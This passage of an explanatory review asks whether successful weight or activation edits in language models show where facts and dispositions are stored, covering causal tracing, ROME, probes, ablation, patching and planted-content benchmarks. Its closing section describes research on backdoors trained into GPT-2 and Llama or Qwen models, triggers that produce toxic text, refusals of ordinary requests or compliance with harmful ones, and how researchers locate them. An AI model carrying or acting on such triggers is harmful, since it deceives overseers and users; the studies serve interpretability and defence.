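where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But tracing located many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. Many seemed to be at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

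If edits work by replacing what a layer stores, an edit at layer 6 should work best on the facts that tracing locates at layer 6. This predicts a sizeable positive correlation between tracing results and edit success, but the correlation was −0.13, so the edits worked very slightly worse on those facts. The minus sign probably doesn't mean much, since the correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

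They also fitted regressions to see what predicts the rewrite score. The choice of edited layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the score (R² = 0.947), and the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%, so tracing adds 0.1 percentage points once the layer is known.

Most of the variation probably comes from the failure at layer 28, since average scores are above 96% at every other layer, so the figure of 0.947 doesn't show that edits need exactly the right layer. The failure has a simple architectural explanation. Layer 28 is the last layer, so no attention remains after it to carry the change from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. The edit therefore can't reach the answer, regardless of what layer 28 stores, if anything.

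### Five kinds of edit

Replacing a fact with a falsehood may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems, some of which resemble tracing more closely. They illustrate these with a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. For each problem they used ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table gives R² for two of these methods, first with the choice of layer alone and then with the tracing effect added.

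| Problem | Aim of the edit | ROME: layer only | ROME: with tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer only | Fine-tuning five layers: with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model's answer to the noisy prompt more likely on the clean one | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
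| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely than it already is | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when noise hides the university's name | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

Of these, Fact Erasure is the most relevant to the argument about storage, because removing an old fact would seem to require editing the place where it is stored, while a new fact might be written almost anywhere. Even here, tracing added no more than 0.3 percentage points with any of the four methods.

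Fact Forcing is the exception. With fine-tuning, tracing added 2.7 points when one layer could change and 3.2 points when five could, and both gains are statistically significant. Fact Forcing is also the problem most like tracing, since both start from a noisy subject and try to recover the correct answer. The other problems share its target or its direction but don't show the same gain, so the noisy input is the likely cause. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using tracing results to choose the layer.

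GPT-J might store a little of each fact in every layer, so that any edit would change part of what is stored. A separate analysis tested this using the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The result was the same, with R² going from 0.927 to 0.929. It also held for GPT-2 XL and for a second set of factual questions.

### How can an edit work where the fact isn't?

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. On this view, tracing finds the layers that contribute the fact, while editing uses the much larger set of layers that could store it.

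An edit can succeed at a layer that didn't store the behaviour, because later layers read only the sum in the residual stream. Suppose that layer 17 of a model adds 5 units in a direction that the remaining layers turn into "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 units in the direction for "Paris" may outweigh it. The edit may also change the input to layer 17, so that layer 17 no longer adds the "Seattle" direction.

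ROME is well suited to finding edits of this kind because its search for the new output vector accounts for what the other layers contribute and makes the vector as strong as necessary. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the edited matrix previously returned anything about Seattle. A successful edit therefore shows that changing this matrix can change the model's answer, but not that the matrix stored the original answer.

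Hase and colleagues find it puzzling that so many layers can supply the same fact. Other researchers have found that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it must matter where information enters the stream. Part of the explanation may be that ROME computes a different vector for each layer, fitted to the layers that come after it, whereas swapping two layers puts their computations where they don't fit the layers around them. None of the experiments above tested this explanation, and Hase and colleagues left their own hypothesis to future work.

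They conclude that causal tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing is about where a running model carries a piece of information, while editing is about where someone can best intervene to change the output. If so, a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found. They don't conclude that tracing is useless, since it helped to show how much the last token of the subject's name matters.

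### Truthfulness and random attention heads

All of this concerns facts, in short English prompts, in models of at most 6 billion weights. The results might be different for a general behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2024) examined one such behaviour, the tendency to answer truthfully when a common misconception suggests a false answer. The study used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong. Truthfulness on this kind of question is much narrower than honesty as a value.

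They began by repeating an earlier experiment that seemed to have located truthfulness in 16 heads. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from the head's activations whether an answer is true or false. They kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then edited the activations directly, by adding to each chosen head's output a vector that points from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. (The second part matters because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing of substance.)

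Wang and Veitch also applied the same edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads. It did much worse there than at the probed heads (p ≈ 10⁻⁸), and for many of the random sets it had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. On its own, this result looks like good evidence that truthfulness is in the 16 probed heads.

The weakness is that the probe and the edit both come from the same activations. Where the probe is inaccurate, the difference between the two averages is also likely to be noisy, and an edit based on it will be poor. Editing the random heads may have failed only because this method produced poor edits for them.

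So Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit available at each set of heads. They trained a rank-one change to the matrix that carries the heads' outputs into the residual stream. For one layer, the edit adds

(a · o) Σ_h W_h b_h

to the stream, where o is the combined output of all the layer's heads, W_h is the part of the matrix that belongs to head h, and a and b are vectors that the training finds. Setting b_h to zero for every head outside the chosen set confines the edit to that set. As with ROME, the edit pushes the stream in a fixed direction by an amount that depends on the input. The training raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones, using pairs of answers from TruthfulQA.

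With these optimised edits, the 16 probed heads did about as well as the same training with every head available. The same random sets that had failed before often did just as well.

Sixteen heads might still give an editor a lot of freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried editing single heads. They sampled 24 at random, and optimised edits at 5 of them matched the full training. None of the 5 had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, editing any one of roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well, so it makes little sense to say that the model stores truthfulness in any one of them.

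The other 19 heads did less well, so location still matters to some extent. The edit also writes to a single head, but its formula lets the strength of the push, a · o, depend on all the heads in the layer. Finally, edits at the probed heads scored slightly better than edits at random heads on one measure, which compared how probable the model found several fixed answers instead of judging what it wrote. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* raises the possibility that the probed heads are specially connected to what the model "knows", as opposed to what it writes, but doesn't treat the scores as good evidence for this.

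Still, the behaviour isn't stored at a location in any useful sense if editing there works no better than editing a random location. And if an edit at an unrelated head can make a model more or less truthful, someone who watches only the 16 probed heads could miss the change.

### Are the editing scores too high to tell us anything?

Defenders of the link between editing and storage can object that ROME's success rates vary too little for a fair comparison with tracing. If nearly every edit at layer 6 scores about 99%, we should expect a correlation near zero even if tracing locates facts perfectly.

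The objection to the correlation at layer 6 is reasonable, but the result doesn't depend on that figure alone. ROME's scores on rewordings of the prompt vary far more, and the choice of layer accounts for only 27.9% of that variation. Adding tracing raised the total to 30.3%. Across all the editing problems and methods that Hase and colleagues tried, tracing never added more than 2.7 percentage points on rewordings, or more than 2 on the measure of whether edits leave similar subjects unchanged. Tracing may contain a little information about how well an edit will generalise, but far less than one would expect if edits worked by replacing stored facts.

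The objection also supports the main point, because scores near the ceiling at almost every layer are why a successful edit is such weak evidence of where the behaviour was stored. In the calculation with Bayes' rule, the high success rate at other layers made a success uninformative, and that rate doesn't depend on whether tracing predicts anything.

### Could causal tracing be at fault?

Alternatively, causal tracing may be bad at finding where facts are stored. Editing might then still be a good guide to storage, and the mismatch would only reflect errors in tracing.

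One reason to be wary of tracing is that its results depend on how many layers the researcher restores at once. With a window of ten layers, restoring "layer 5" means restoring layers 1 to 10, while restoring "layer 1" means restoring only layers 1 to 5. This biases the results towards layer 5 over the layers just below it. As the window shrinks, the peaks for individual facts move towards the first and last layers.

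Hase and colleagues checked their result against a different method, in which they set a layer's MLP outputs to zero at the subject's tokens and measured how much of the correct answer's probability disappeared. This didn't predict editing success either. But the agreement of two methods isn't proof that either is right. As *LACUNA* (2026) points out, testing one localisation method against another is circular, because it only measures whether they agree. *LACUNA* gets around this by fixing where a model will store something before the model learns it. (The next section takes up tests of that kind.)

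Even if tracing is worthless, it would still be hard to infer storage from a successful edit, because ROME succeeds at nearly every layer. If a successful edit were a sign of storage, GPT-J would have to store each fact at nearly every layer. That may be true, since models could store facts redundantly. But an edit to one layer leaves the copies in the other layers unchanged. It would have to succeed by outweighing those copies, so its success still wouldn't depend on what the edited layer had held.

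Wang and Veitch found that editing random attention heads worked as well as editing deliberately chosen ones. Their result doesn't involve causal tracing.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

GPT-J dates from 2021 and Alpaca-7B from 2023. Nobody appears to have directly replicated the central GPT-J result, by comparing tracing and editing fact by fact, on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) reports that Hase's 2024 doctoral thesis confirmed the result on further models. Datta, Liu and Chhabra also studied how editing success varies by layer in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B (released by Google in 2025).

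For each model and dataset, they edited every fact at every layer with a repaired version of ROME. They then compared using the best layer for each fact with using a single layer for all of them. The single layer did nearly as well. On CounterFact, for instance, both policies scored 100% for Gemma. On a set of biographical statements, the single layer scored 85% against 93%, but this was still well above the 68% from choosing the layer by causal tracing.

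Datta and colleagues call these layers golden, and find that which layers are golden depends much more on the model than on the data. This fits the regressions on GPT-J, in which an edit's success depended heavily on the layer edited and hardly at all on where the particular fact was located. Some layers seem to be good places to edit in general, whatever the fact.

The choice of layer matters more in these experiments than in those on GPT-J. On a set of factual questions, the new answer scored 82% for Gemma with layers chosen at random, against 95% with layers chosen by a gradient-based method. For LLaMA2 the scores were much closer, at 95.8% and 96.3%. Datta and colleagues also report that causal tracing beats random choice. So tracing can be a useful rule of thumb for choosing a layer, even if it doesn't locate any given fact.

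They take the existence of golden layers to suggest that models don't spread the knowledge relevant for editing evenly across their layers. This is close to the inference in dispute, and their own figures give a reason to doubt it. For Gemma on CounterFact, the best layer to edit was

- layer 35 for giving the new answer on the edited prompt,
- layer 40 for giving it on rewordings,
- layer 0 for leaving facts about other subjects alone,
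- layer 0 again for answering questions that follow from the new fact, and
- layer 11 for the average of all these measures.

Only the measure of success changed, not the facts. If the best layer to edit were the layer that stores the fact, where Gemma stores its facts would depend on which test the researchers used. Layer 8, which is 27 layers below the best-scoring layer, also scored 99.4% on the edited prompt.

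Editing researchers still use causal tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) traces Llama-3.1-8B, finds a peak at layer 4 and edits the layers around it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses tracing to pick layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, and also compares eight candidate ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each. Comparing ranges is a sensible way to find where editing works, but it doesn't make a successful edit evidence that the model already stored the behaviour in those layers.

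### Edits guided by mechanism

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the best case that locating a fact in a model helps with editing it. They accept that causal tracing is a poor guide, and found that edits based on it often did no better than updating the whole model. They argue that the problem is judging a component only by its effect on the final output, and that understanding better how the model recalls a fact leads to better edits.

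On this account, recall has two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, MLP layers at the fact-lookup stage add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream. Later components, at the extraction stage, pick out the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only effects on the output tend to select the extraction components, because these affect the output most directly.

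They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about which sport each of 1,567 athletes plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned the models to assign false sports to 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the lookup layers, the components chosen by tracing, or randomly chosen components. All three sets contained the same number of weights.

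The differences appeared in tests beyond the prompt used for editing. On multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the alternatives did. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and checked whether the other half came back. Up to 63% of the lost facts returned after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. On CounterFact, where they had to find the lookup layers by a different method, editing them again held up best on rewordings and multiple-choice questions.

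As Guo and colleagues say, this partly answers Hase and his co-authors, because some ways of locating facts do help an editor. But their results don't support the simple argument that a successful edit shows where the model stored something, and one of them is among the clearest counterexamples. After the edits guided by tracing, probes on the early layers could still recover the athletes' original sports with nearly 100% accuracy. The edits had changed the answer but left the original information in place, and a different form of question or a little retraining could bring it out again.

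Edits to the lookup layers stood out because they lasted better than edits elsewhere, and Guo and colleagues had evidence for those layers before they made any edit. Together, these findings support a claim about storage much better than the success of an edit alone, but they aren't conclusive. The lookup layers had no clear advantage when the task was to reassign every player of a sport to golf. The probe results are also somewhat biased towards these layers, because Guo and colleagues chose them as the ones where probes begin to succeed, and changing them is bound to disrupt the probes. The multiple-choice and retraining tests don't have that problem, although the retraining test was informative only for the individual athletes. In the other tasks, retraining brought the facts back too easily or hardly at all, wherever the edit had been made.

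The experiment also relied on the sports facts having only three possible answers, which made it easy to train a probe for each answer and follow it through the layers. Even CounterFact was too varied for this, and a value such as honesty would be harder to probe.

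## What evidence would show where a trained disposition is stored?

A claim about where a disposition is stored is stronger when it rests on evidence other than a successful edit. Guo and colleagues had such evidence for their claim about sports facts. Six kinds of evidence could help. A probe can show that a site's activations contain information about the disposition. Removing the site, or transplanting its activations from one run to another, tests whether the model uses the site. Checking that other behaviours survive the intervention, and repeating it at random sites, can rule out some other explanations of a positive result. Only the sixth, following the site through training, bears directly on whether training put the disposition there.

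### Reading the disposition with a probe

If a probe can predict a model's behaviour from the activations at a site, those activations contain information about the behaviour, but the model may not use it.

MLP blocks provide a clear example. In GPT-2 Small, a block's down-projection matrix takes a vector with 3,072 entries and outputs one with 768, so it maps at least 2,304 dimensions of its input, three quarters of the total, to zero. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined one direction in the input to such a matrix. The part of that direction that the matrix discards separated two kinds of sentence better than the part it passes on. A probe could use the discarded part to tell the sentences apart, but changing that part has no effect on the model's output.

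A probe may also detect the situation instead of the disposition. For example, it can probably detect a backdoor's trigger in the input even in a model without the backdoor, since any model has to represent its input. Running the same probe on the model from before the relevant training helps, because only a difference between the two models could be due to that training.

A poor probe result isn't a reason to ignore a site. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* found single attention heads where probes were inaccurate but an edit could still control truthfulness.

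### Removing the site

Researchers remove a site by setting its output to zero or replacing it with the site's output on an unrelated prompt. If the behaviour disappears, the model needed the site for it, at least on the prompts they tried. If the behaviour remains, the site may still contribute to it.

Suppose a model flatters the user whenever the total push in some direction of the residual stream exceeds 5 units, and only sites A and B push in that direction. In one version, each site contributes 6 units, so either is enough to cause flattery, while in the other each contributes 3, so both are required.

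| | A and B push 6 each | A and B push 3 each |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 12: flatters | 6: flatters |
| Remove A | 6: flatters | 3: doesn't |
| Remove A and B | 0: doesn't | 0: doesn't |
| Transplant A's output into a run where neither site pushes | 6: flatters | 3: doesn't |
| Transplant both outputs into that run | 12: flatters | 6: flatters |

In the first version, A and B both store the disposition, and removing either one alone changes nothing. Someone who tried one site at a time would wrongly conclude that neither stores it. In the second version, the model needs both A and B to produce flattery, so removing either one stops it. Someone who removed only A could mistake it for the one place where the model stores the disposition.

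Testing sites together solves the problem here, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of layers. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers and more than 4 billion possible sets. Measuring the size of the push, and not just whether the model flatters, is also an improvement and takes less computation. In the first version, this measurement falls from 12 to 6 when A is removed.

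### Compensation after a removal

Measuring the push works only if the rest of the network carries on as before. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that it often doesn't. They studied a 7-billion-weight model of the Chinchilla type on 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact, and measured each layer's importance in two ways:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token, with all other layers' outputs fixed.
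- The total effect is how much that score falls when the researcher removes the layer's output and lets later layers react.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, because later layers made up for part of the loss. One would expect it to be at least as large, since a removal can also disrupt later layers. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after attention layer 18 was removed. Some late MLP layers normally lower the preferred token's score, and they lowered it less once the layer promoting that token was removed. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost score. Measured by removal, a layer that contributes 10 units would then appear to contribute 3.

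McGrath and colleagues describe the extreme case with a small model:

y = x + f(x, u), where f(x, u) = 0 if x = u, and f(x, u) = u otherwise

Normally x equals u, so the backup f adds nothing and the output y equals u. If a researcher sets x to zero, f becomes u and y does not change, however precisely it is measured. This differs from the case where A and B each push 6 units, because B pushes all along, while f adds nothing until the first component fails.

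Real compensation was only partial, so removing a layer still gives some signal. Measuring every later layer's direct effect before and after the removal can also reveal the compensation. It is less clear which layers should then be said to store the disposition. An auditor who wants to know how a model normally produces the disposition should look at the layer that produces it in the intact model, but a developer who wants to delete it also has to deal with the later layers that compensate.

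These experiments show that finding little effect from removing a site is poor evidence that the site is unimportant. They concern facts in a single model, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, so we can't infer from them how common compensation is for habits or values.

### Transplanting activations

Activation patching runs a model on one prompt, stores the activation at a site, and copies it into a run on another prompt. If copying an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation carried enough information to determine the answer. In causal tracing, a version of this method, the second prompt is a noisy copy of the first.

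A successful transplant is better evidence than a successful edit of what a site normally contributes. The transplanted activation is one that the site produced in an ordinary run, while the vector that ROME computes may be one that the layer would never output by itself.

This advantage shrinks when researchers transplant only part of an activation. A feature such as "the first name is the repeated one" may correspond to a single direction, spread over many neurons, and copying the whole activation would move everything else along with it. So they copy only the component along a direction v:

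h_new = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

where h_A is the activation from the first run and h_B the one from the second. The resulting vector mixes two runs, and the model may never have produced anything like it.

Makelov and colleagues use a toy network with three hidden units to show what can go wrong. For an input x, the hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns its input. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal.

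On the input 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1). Transplanting the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on the input 5 changes the vector to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for the input 5, even though the transplant left the third unit unchanged. The transplant used a difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second unit, which is otherwise inactive.

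Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then has John give a bottle of milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary", partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find the direction whose transplant best changes the model's answer. They applied it at two places in layer 8 and measured how much each transplant reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

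| What they transplanted | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the next components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three transplants give much the same result. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the down-projection discards, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't have stored anything.

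They also connect this to weight editing by approximating ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions along a single direction. When they removed the part of each direction that the unedited matrix discards, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. This suggests that ROME can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because the edit turns information about the subject that the layer had been discarding into the new answer.

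### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such results illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly object that good directions also meet the test for an illusion. In the toy network, the third unit is the obvious right answer, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), includes a part that the output weights cancel out, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Without that part, a transplant from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the test would classify this direction as an illusion.

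Wu and colleagues also think the experiments are weak. The MLP transplant changed which name GPT-2 Small preferred in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it would probably not work for others.

The toy calculation is correct, so a direction isn't necessarily spurious just because its effect disappears when part of it is discarded. Makelov and colleagues had noted that which directions count as unused in the toy network depends on the choice of coordinates. They also have a reasonable answer on the 4.2%, which is that several components usually share a signal, so one alone needn't be able to change the answer.

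The objection doesn't account for the results of transplanting the whole MLP activation or of the experiment with random weights. The two groups also largely agree about the location. Wu and colleagues ran their own tests and concluded that the MLP layers carry almost no information about the names' positions. Researchers trying to locate a disposition should transplant the whole activation as well as the chosen direction, and test the direction on examples that weren't used to find it.

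Wu and colleagues also found a real counterpart to the toy case in which the model needs both sites. They traced the position signal mainly to the attention heads of layer 8. Transplanting the heads' combined output changed the answer as intended about 48% of the time. Transplanting the outputs of the two most important heads together did so less than 20% of the time, and transplanting any single head's output never did, so testing the heads one by one would have found no effect.

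### Checking other behaviours and other sites

Removing enough of a network eliminates almost any behaviour, so a removal is weak evidence of where a behaviour is stored unless other behaviours survive it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, left the lowest layer out of their removal tests because damaging it impaired the model's memory of every text.

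The strength of this check depends on which other behaviours the researcher tests. For a memorised sentence, other memorised sentences are a natural choice. It is harder to say which behaviours should survive the removal of a value. Removing a model's honesty should change its answers in many situations, and training on one value can shift others, so some effect on other behaviours doesn't necessarily mean the researcher has the wrong site.

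Another check is to compare the proposed site with random ones. If removing 1% of a model's neurons abolishes a behaviour, removing random sets of the same size from the same layers shows whether the choice of neurons mattered. When the test involves an edit, the comparison is fair only if the edit is optimised separately for each random site. Even then, if editing the random sites works as well as editing the proposed one, all of the sites may store the disposition, as in the toy case where A and B push 6 units each, or none of them may.

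### Following the site through training

All the tests so far examine a finished model, so they can't show how the disposition got there. Researchers need checkpoints from before and after the model acquired it to show that. If a site's weights never changed between those checkpoints, training can't have put the disposition there during that period, even if the finished model depends on the site.

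A change in the weights proves much less, since training changes most weights for many reasons. A better test would be to swap the site's weights between the old and trained models, checking whether the disposition disappears from the trained model and appears in the old one. As in the toy cases, training may have changed two sites that are each sufficient for the disposition, or two that only work together. The old and new weights may also be incompatible, so a failed swap would be ambiguous.

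Comparing two checkpoints may not be enough to show where a disposition is stored. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes that a model may memorise a text, forget it and memorise it again during training, so the weights that hold the text at the end may not be the ones that held it first. Most developers don't publish intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers can trace these changes in only a few open models.

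### Testing localisation methods on planted content

Edits are more useful for testing localisation methods than for confirming a location. If researchers choose which weights a model will use to learn something new, they can test whether a localisation method identifies those weights.

To build their injection benchmark, Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older data. For each sentence, they randomly picked a small share of the columns in the MLP down-projections, across all layers, and fine-tuned only those columns until the model had memorised the sentence. Each column belongs to one neuron (one entry of the vector that enters the matrix), so they knew which neurons held the new sentence.

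They then used five localisation methods to select a fixed percentage of neurons in each layer. The table shows the share of the correct neurons that each method found when 1% of the columns held the sentence.

| | GPT-2 XL, naming 1% | GPT-2 XL, naming 5% | Pythia-6.9B, naming 1% | Pythia-6.9B, naming 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7% | 48.1% | 36.8% | 76.4% |
| Slimming | 19.3% | 41.1% | 39.9% | 66.5% |
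| Integrated gradients | 4.3% | 13.3% | 12.8% | 27.2% |
| Zero-Out | 4.1% | 13.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Activations | 2.1% | 12.0% | 7.9% | 27.3% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Hard Concrete and Slimming come from research on pruning, which looks for parts a network doesn't need. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each neuron as its activation rises from zero to its normal value. Zero-Out removes neurons one at a time. The last method ranks neurons by how strongly they contribute to the layer's output.

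All five methods beat chance, but even the best missed most of the right neurons when it could select only 1% of all neurons. Zero-Out's poor result in GPT-2 XL is what we would expect from the toy cases, since removing one neuron may have little effect when about 3,000 jointly store a sentence. Its score rose to 14.3% when the sentence occupied 0.1% of the columns and the method selected 0.1% of the neurons.

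The injection benchmark does not cover text that a model memorised in ordinary training, so Chang and colleagues added a deletion benchmark. They collected 505 sequences that each of two Pythia models could already recite and 105 that GPT-2 XL could, including poems, quotations and software licences. Because nobody knows which neurons hold these sequences, they switched off the neurons that each method identified and measured how much of the target sequence the model forgot and whether it still remembered the others. They preferred switching neurons off to editing them because an edit can succeed even at the wrong place.

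Switching off the 0.5% of Pythia-6.9B's neurons selected by Hard Concrete made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. But erasing the target without damaging other memorised sequences was difficult with every method, so the neurons weren't specific to one text.

The two benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order, which is some reason to think that injection tests are informative about trained content. But a good injection score doesn't prove that a method works on trained content. For each model in the injection benchmark, the researchers picked neurons at random and trained them only to store one new sentence. A model learns ordinary text along with everything else, and may use the same neurons for many sequences, as the deletion results suggest. It may also use attention, which the injection benchmark excludes. A method could do well on injected sentences by detecting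 weights that look recently altered, which wouldn't help it locate a poem from the original training data. The deletion benchmark can't fully show whether a method works on trained content either, because it relies on removing components, and others may compensate.

*LACUNA* makes the injection more like ordinary training. Boglioni and colleagues continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of normal text and personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights eligible for the injection. Texts about a group could change only that group's weights, while normal text could change all of them. The injected weights no longer stood out much, because a classifier for detecting them scored 0.485, against 0.438 for guessing.

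The experiment tests unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget something, by where they change the weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set ranks above one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise ordinary method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It suppressed the addresses nearly as well as a method that knew the right weights, which scored 0.915. After some further fine-tuning on other people's details, however, the models unlearned with SimNPO gave away more of the addresses. (For phone and driver's licence numbers, the two methods held up equally well.)

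So a method can remove a fact from a model's answers even when the weights it changes are almost unrelated to where training stored the fact. The design also shows how few constraints there are on where facts can be stored, since a scattered 5% of the weights was enough to memorise many of the profiles. A model trained without that restriction might use more weights. Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary training may not localise memories much at all, in which case there would be no small set of weights for a better method to find.

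Both tests planted facts or fixed strings of text. To test flattery in a comparable way, researchers would have to train the habit into chosen weights only and then check the localisation method on conversations unlike those in the training data. To test a value, they would first have to show that the model had learned the value and not just a collection of separate responses.

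## Where does training put a disposition?

Training and editing can give a model the same behaviour through different weights. A model with only two weights is enough to show how. It computes

y = a·b·x

and starts with a = 1 and b = 1, so it returns its input unchanged. The new behaviour is to return four times the input, and any two weights whose product is 4 will produce it.

An editor who has picked a as the site sets a to 4 and leaves b at 1. Training adjusts both weights. If x is 1 and the error is ½(ab − 4)², gradient descent with extremely small steps (gradient flow) changes the weights at the rates

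da/dt = (4 − ab)b and db/dt = (4 − ab)a

The product of a and its rate of change equals the product of b and its rate of change, so a² and b² grow by equal amounts and a² − b² stays constant. This difference starts at 0, so training must end with a = b = 2.

Now suppose the model starts with a = 2 and b = 0.5. It still returns its input, so it behaves exactly like the original. But a² − b² is now 3.75, and training ends near a = 2.51 and b = 1.59.

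To see which weight holds the new behaviour, we can reset one weight to its starting value and look at the output for x = 1, which was 1 before the change and 4 after.

| | Final a | Final b | Output with the old a | Output with the old b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a, starting from (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Training from (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training from (2, 0.5) | 2.51 | 1.59 | 3.19 | 1.25 |

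After the edit, the new behaviour depends entirely on the change to a. After training from equal weights, the changes to a and b contribute equally. After training from (2, 0.5), most of the new behaviour comes from the change to b, because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight, and a started larger. Where training puts a behaviour therefore depends on the starting weights as well as the behaviour.

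The two-weight model leaves out a lot. Real training takes larger steps, usually with variants of gradient descent that don't keep a² − b² fixed. Many developers also use weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights and would slowly pull a and b together. More importantly, every pair of weights with a product of 4 in the two-weight model gives the same output for every x, whereas two sets of weights in a real model can agree on the training examples and disagree on other inputs, so which set training finds can matter a lot.

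### Backdoors

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt to locate a backdoor acquired in training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they had inserted a three-word trigger and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one. The backdoor was fairly weak. When the trigger was present, a classifier gave the model's text an average toxicity probability of 0.29.

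They then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. Doing this to the MLP block in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the toxicity score to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing attention in the same layers had less effect, and replacing components after layer 8 had little. Replacing either component of layer 1 left the model unable to write coherently. The finished model seemed to rely mainly on early MLP blocks for its backdoor.

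But Lamparth and Reuel got a different result when they froze an MLP block's weights during fine-tuning, so that training couldn't change them. They tried this separately with layers 2, 13, 16 and 22, and the score fell to between 0.12 and 0.14 every time. Freezing layer 22 weakened the backdoor as much as freezing layer 2, even though the backdoor hardly depended on layer 22 in the model trained without restrictions. They point out that freezing a component alters the whole course of training, so it may produce a different backdoor instead of the same one with a part missing. A freezing experiment can therefore show that training does worse when it can't change a layer, but not that unrestricted training would put the backdoor in that layer.

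They also warn that their findings don't apply to backdoors made by editing matrices directly, as ROME does. This restriction is sensible because they studied only backdoors from fine-tuning.

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads in two larger models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used LoRA adapters to plant three backdoors in each model. One made the model classify world news as sports, another made it refuse ordinary requests, and the third made it comply with harmful ones. To rank the heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with the trigger, transplanted the average into runs without the trigger, and measured how much more probable the planted response became. They then removed the highest-ranked heads. The table shows how often the trigger still produced the planted response.

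| | No heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news label | 100% | 29% | 10% |
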